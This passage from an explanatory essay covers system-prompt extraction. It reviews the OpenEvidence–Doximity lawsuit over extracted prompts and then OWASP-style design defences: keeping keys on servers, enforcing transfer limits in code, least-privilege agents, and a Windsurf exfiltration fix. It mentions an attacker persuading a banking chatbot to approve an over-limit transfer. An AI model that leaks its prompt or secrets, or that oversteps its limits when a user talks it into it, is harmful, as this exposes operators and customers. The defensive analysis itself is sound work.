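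By February 2026, OpenEvidence had dropped its trade-secret claims against Doximity as well. Bloomberg Law reported that Judge Richard Stearns let OpenEvidence proceed with claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, and let Doximity pursue its own claims. On 15 October 2026, all three companies told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Five days later, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) described the dispute as settled.

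These cases leave open whether a prompt that people can extract is a trade secret. The surviving claims are a modest sign that contracts and access rules may be more useful to an operator in court. A company can forbid extraction in its terms of use and check who its users are without improving its filters.

One more patch probably adds little to an operator's legal case. The legal test is whether the protective measures were reasonable, and an operator with clear terms, controlled accounts, a defensive instruction and a filter already has some evidence that they were. An operator with none of these would gain much more from the first measure than from the fifth. If the prompt has already appeared online, a patch can't help much legally either, because publicly available information has traditionally not qualified for protection.

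### Designing for disclosure

An operator can also change the product so that a leak does less damage. Yang and colleagues found a travel application with a mapping service's key in its prompt. The developer could instead store the key on the application's own server. When a user asks for directions, the model would write a request with the start and destination. A program on the server would add the key, call the mapping service and pass the route back to the model. Someone who extracted the prompt would learn that the application can look up routes, but wouldn't get the key, because the model never received it.

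The same approach works for permissions. In OWASP's banking example, the program that carries out transfers should check the day's total against the customer's limit every time. It should identify the customer from the login, not from anything the model or the user writes. The prompt can still mention the limit so the chatbot can explain it. If a customer persuaded the chatbot to approve a $50,000 transfer over the limit, the program would still block it.

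OWASP recommends this separation for any control that must always work, because a program applies a rule the same way each time and leaves a record that people can inspect. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP advises using several agents, each with only the access its task requires. A comparable fix for Windsurf would stop the web-reading tool from sending local files to outside addresses, whether or not the attacker had seen the prompt.

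These changes take more work at the start than adding a sentence to the prompt, because someone has to write, test and maintain the server code. But the protection doesn't depend on λ. A key that isn't in the prompt is as safe from extraction after a thousand attempts as after one, and it stays safe when the operator changes models. The patch with a 60-day mean would almost certainly have failed within a year and exposed the key.

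Code can enforce a payment limit, but it can't easily judge whether a reply is tactful or a medical answer is suitably cautious. OWASP suggests using separate systems to check the output for harmful content, but these also make mistakes. Most instructions in a typical prompt concern tone, format and the steps of a task, and the model has to receive these in some form.

This design also does little against cloning, because the task logic stays in the prompt. A developer can reduce what one leak reveals by moving some steps into ordinary code, or by giving the model only the instructions relevant to the current request. An attacker would then have to ask about many different tasks to collect all the instructions. For the text still in the prompt, the operator still has to weigh the cost of a patch against the days of protection it adds.
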